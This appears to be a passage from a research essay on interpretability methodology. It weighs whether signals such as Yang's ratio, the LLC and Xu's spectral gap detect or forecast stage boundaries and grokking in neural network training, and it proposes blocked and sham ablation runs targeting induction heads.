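Yang changed the training of an image network that learns without labels. This network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a teacher, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the student's past weights. Yang trained the student normally for two epochs, then continued from the same checkpoint with one change. When the teacher became a plain copy of the student, the logarithm of Yang's ratio rose by 1.90 within one batch, while the loss fluctuated too much to interpret. In a version with smaller batches, the logarithm differed from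 the normal run's by 0.50 within 25 batches, while the losses differed by 0.06. Yang used one seed per condition and chose the thresholds after seeing the results.

The experiment shows that a signal can respond sooner than the loss, but it doesn't test whether a stage boundary corresponds to a mechanism in the network, because both changes altered the whole training procedure and neither targeted a known part of the network. In separate runs from scratch, a change that reduced the final clustering accuracy from about 55 to 25 per cent and a change that raised it to about 70 per cent both moved the signal away from the normal run by the second epoch, so an early departure did not show whether accuracy would rise or fall.

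Urdshals and Urdshals took a model whose heads had divided the numbers between them and continued training it on lists with smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. The weights moved to a different arrangement, called copy-suppression, in which one head copies every number and the other partly counteracts it. Training a copy-suppression model further on the original data did not reverse the change. The data evidently affect which structure forms, but switching the data also changes the loss and the outputs, so this experiment cannot isolate the structure's effect on the detectors.

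A cleaner experiment would target induction heads, which finish forming at the step 17,000 boundary in Hoogland and colleagues' language model. These heads sit in the second layer and use the first layer's record of which token came before each position. An experimenter could copy the checkpoint at step 8,000 many times and continue training each copy. In the blocked copies, the experimenter would cut the connection from the first layer to the weights that help determine where second-layer heads attend. In the sham copies, the experimenter would cut a connection of the same size to the weights that determine what those heads pass on. Induction does not need this second connection. The other copies would continue unchanged.

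| Boundary in blocked runs | Boundary in sham runs | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late in every detector | At the usual step | The boundary marks the formation of induction heads |
| At the usual step | At the usual step | The schedule, the data, the analysis or another mechanism produces it |
| Missing or late | Missing or late | Any cut of this size disturbs training |
| Missing or late in one detector only | At the usual step | The detectors respond to different events |

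Only the results in the first row would be strong evidence that the boundary marks a reorganisation and that all the detectors detect it. Even a few runs could be informative. If the boundary appears in all five sham runs and in none of the five blocked runs, the probability of a split this clean by chance is 1 in 252.

The sham cut has to match the blocking cut closely. Cutting a connection leaves some weights unused, which can immediately lower the LLC, so the experimenter should compare blocked runs with sham runs, not with the same run before the cut. Both cuts should also raise the loss by about the same amount at first, or the blocked run may look different because it has more to relearn. For essential dynamics, all the runs need the same principal components, fitted on separate runs, because otherwise each run would have its own axes.

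The experimenter could also restore the connection later, at step 12,000, 18,000 or 27,000 in different groups of runs. If the boundary marks the formation of induction heads, both detectors should place it later when the connection is restored later. This would supply the variation in timing that the comparison between seeds lacked. Restoring the connection would also disturb the weights, so a boundary exactly at that step would be uninformative. The boundary should appear after a delay, as the heads form, and the sham runs should have no such delay.

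One objection is that an intervention, such as removing induction heads, creates a new training run and can't change the original. A network that loses a connection at step 8,000 then learns different things, so the absence of a boundary in that run may be weak evidence about why the original run had one.

The claim that the formation of induction heads caused the boundary is already about more than one run, because it implies that the boundary would not have appeared then if the heads had not formed. Any evidence for this has to come from a run in which they formed differently or not at all. Copies of one checkpoint make a fairer comparison than separate seeds because they share every training step up to the point where they split. The unchanged copies, trained on different data orders after step 8,000, show how much the boundary moves without any intervention.

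The objection still has some force when the blocked network finds another way to do the task. Urdshals and Urdshals mention earlier findings that parts of a network can compensate when researchers disable others. If a blocked network built a substitute for induction heads, the boundary might reappear, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the boundary had nothing to do with copying from context. The experimenter could detect this by testing whether the blocked network can copy from context. If it can, the second row of the table doesn't rule out the mechanism.

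### Predicting a boundary before it happens

Making a prediction in advance prevents researchers from choosing tolerances and matches after seeing the data. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can falsify, and a dated forecast is such a claim. The usual detectors are poorly suited to forecasting because the principal components and the smoothing of the LLC curve both depend on later checkpoints, so they can confirm a boundary only some time after it has passed.

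Yang argues that the ratio at step 100, together with the weight decay, predicts whether a network will grok and roughly when. But the ratio was also well above 1 in the runs without weight decay, which ended with the highest ratios. In these experiments, the forecast came from the weight decay, which the researcher sets before training. Yang fits the time to grok as proportional to the weight decay to the power of −1.23 and says the fit is within about 10 per cent at every weight decay. At a weight decay of 0.2, however, the formula gives 65,006 steps, 26 per cent below the observed average of 88,033. A fairer test would use a weight decay outside the fitted range. At 0.05 the formula predicts grokking at about step 360,000, and a researcher could record that prediction before starting the run.

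In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) proposes a precursor based on weight updates. Xu collects a window of recent updates, often about ten, and calculates how strongly they concentrate in a few directions. This gives a list of sizes in decreasing order, and the gap is the drop where one size exceeds the next by the largest ratio. In Xu's theory, a transition occurs when this gap opens or closes. Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded every grokking event observed, with counts of 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and 1 of 24 without.

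This signal is computed without evaluating the loss, but it still depends on the gradient of the loss and the learning rate, because both affect every update. If the two sizes on either side of the gap are 18 and 10, their difference is 8 and their ratio is 1.8. A tenfold cut in the learning rate initially shrinks them to 1.8 and 1, which reduces the difference to 0.8 but leaves the ratio unchanged. An analyst who monitors the difference could mistake the cut for a transition. A window that contains updates from before and after the cut may distort the ratio too. Weight decay also directly affects every update, so runs with and without it may have different gaps whether or not they grok. A fair test of the precursor would compare runs with the same weight decay, some of which grok within the training time and some of which don't.

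Yang's crossing shows that a signal can precede a boundary without being enough to forecast it. A precursor becomes useful when someone fixes its threshold on one set of runs, forecasts a date with a margin of error for new runs while they are still training, and counts false alarms as well as hits. The forecast must also beat guessing the date from an earlier run, which works well when boundaries vary little between seeds. The blocked runs with different restoration dates would be a better test, because the boundary should move and the earlier run's date would be wrong. The forecaster would know when the connection was restored but would have to judge from the signals how long the induction heads would then take to form.
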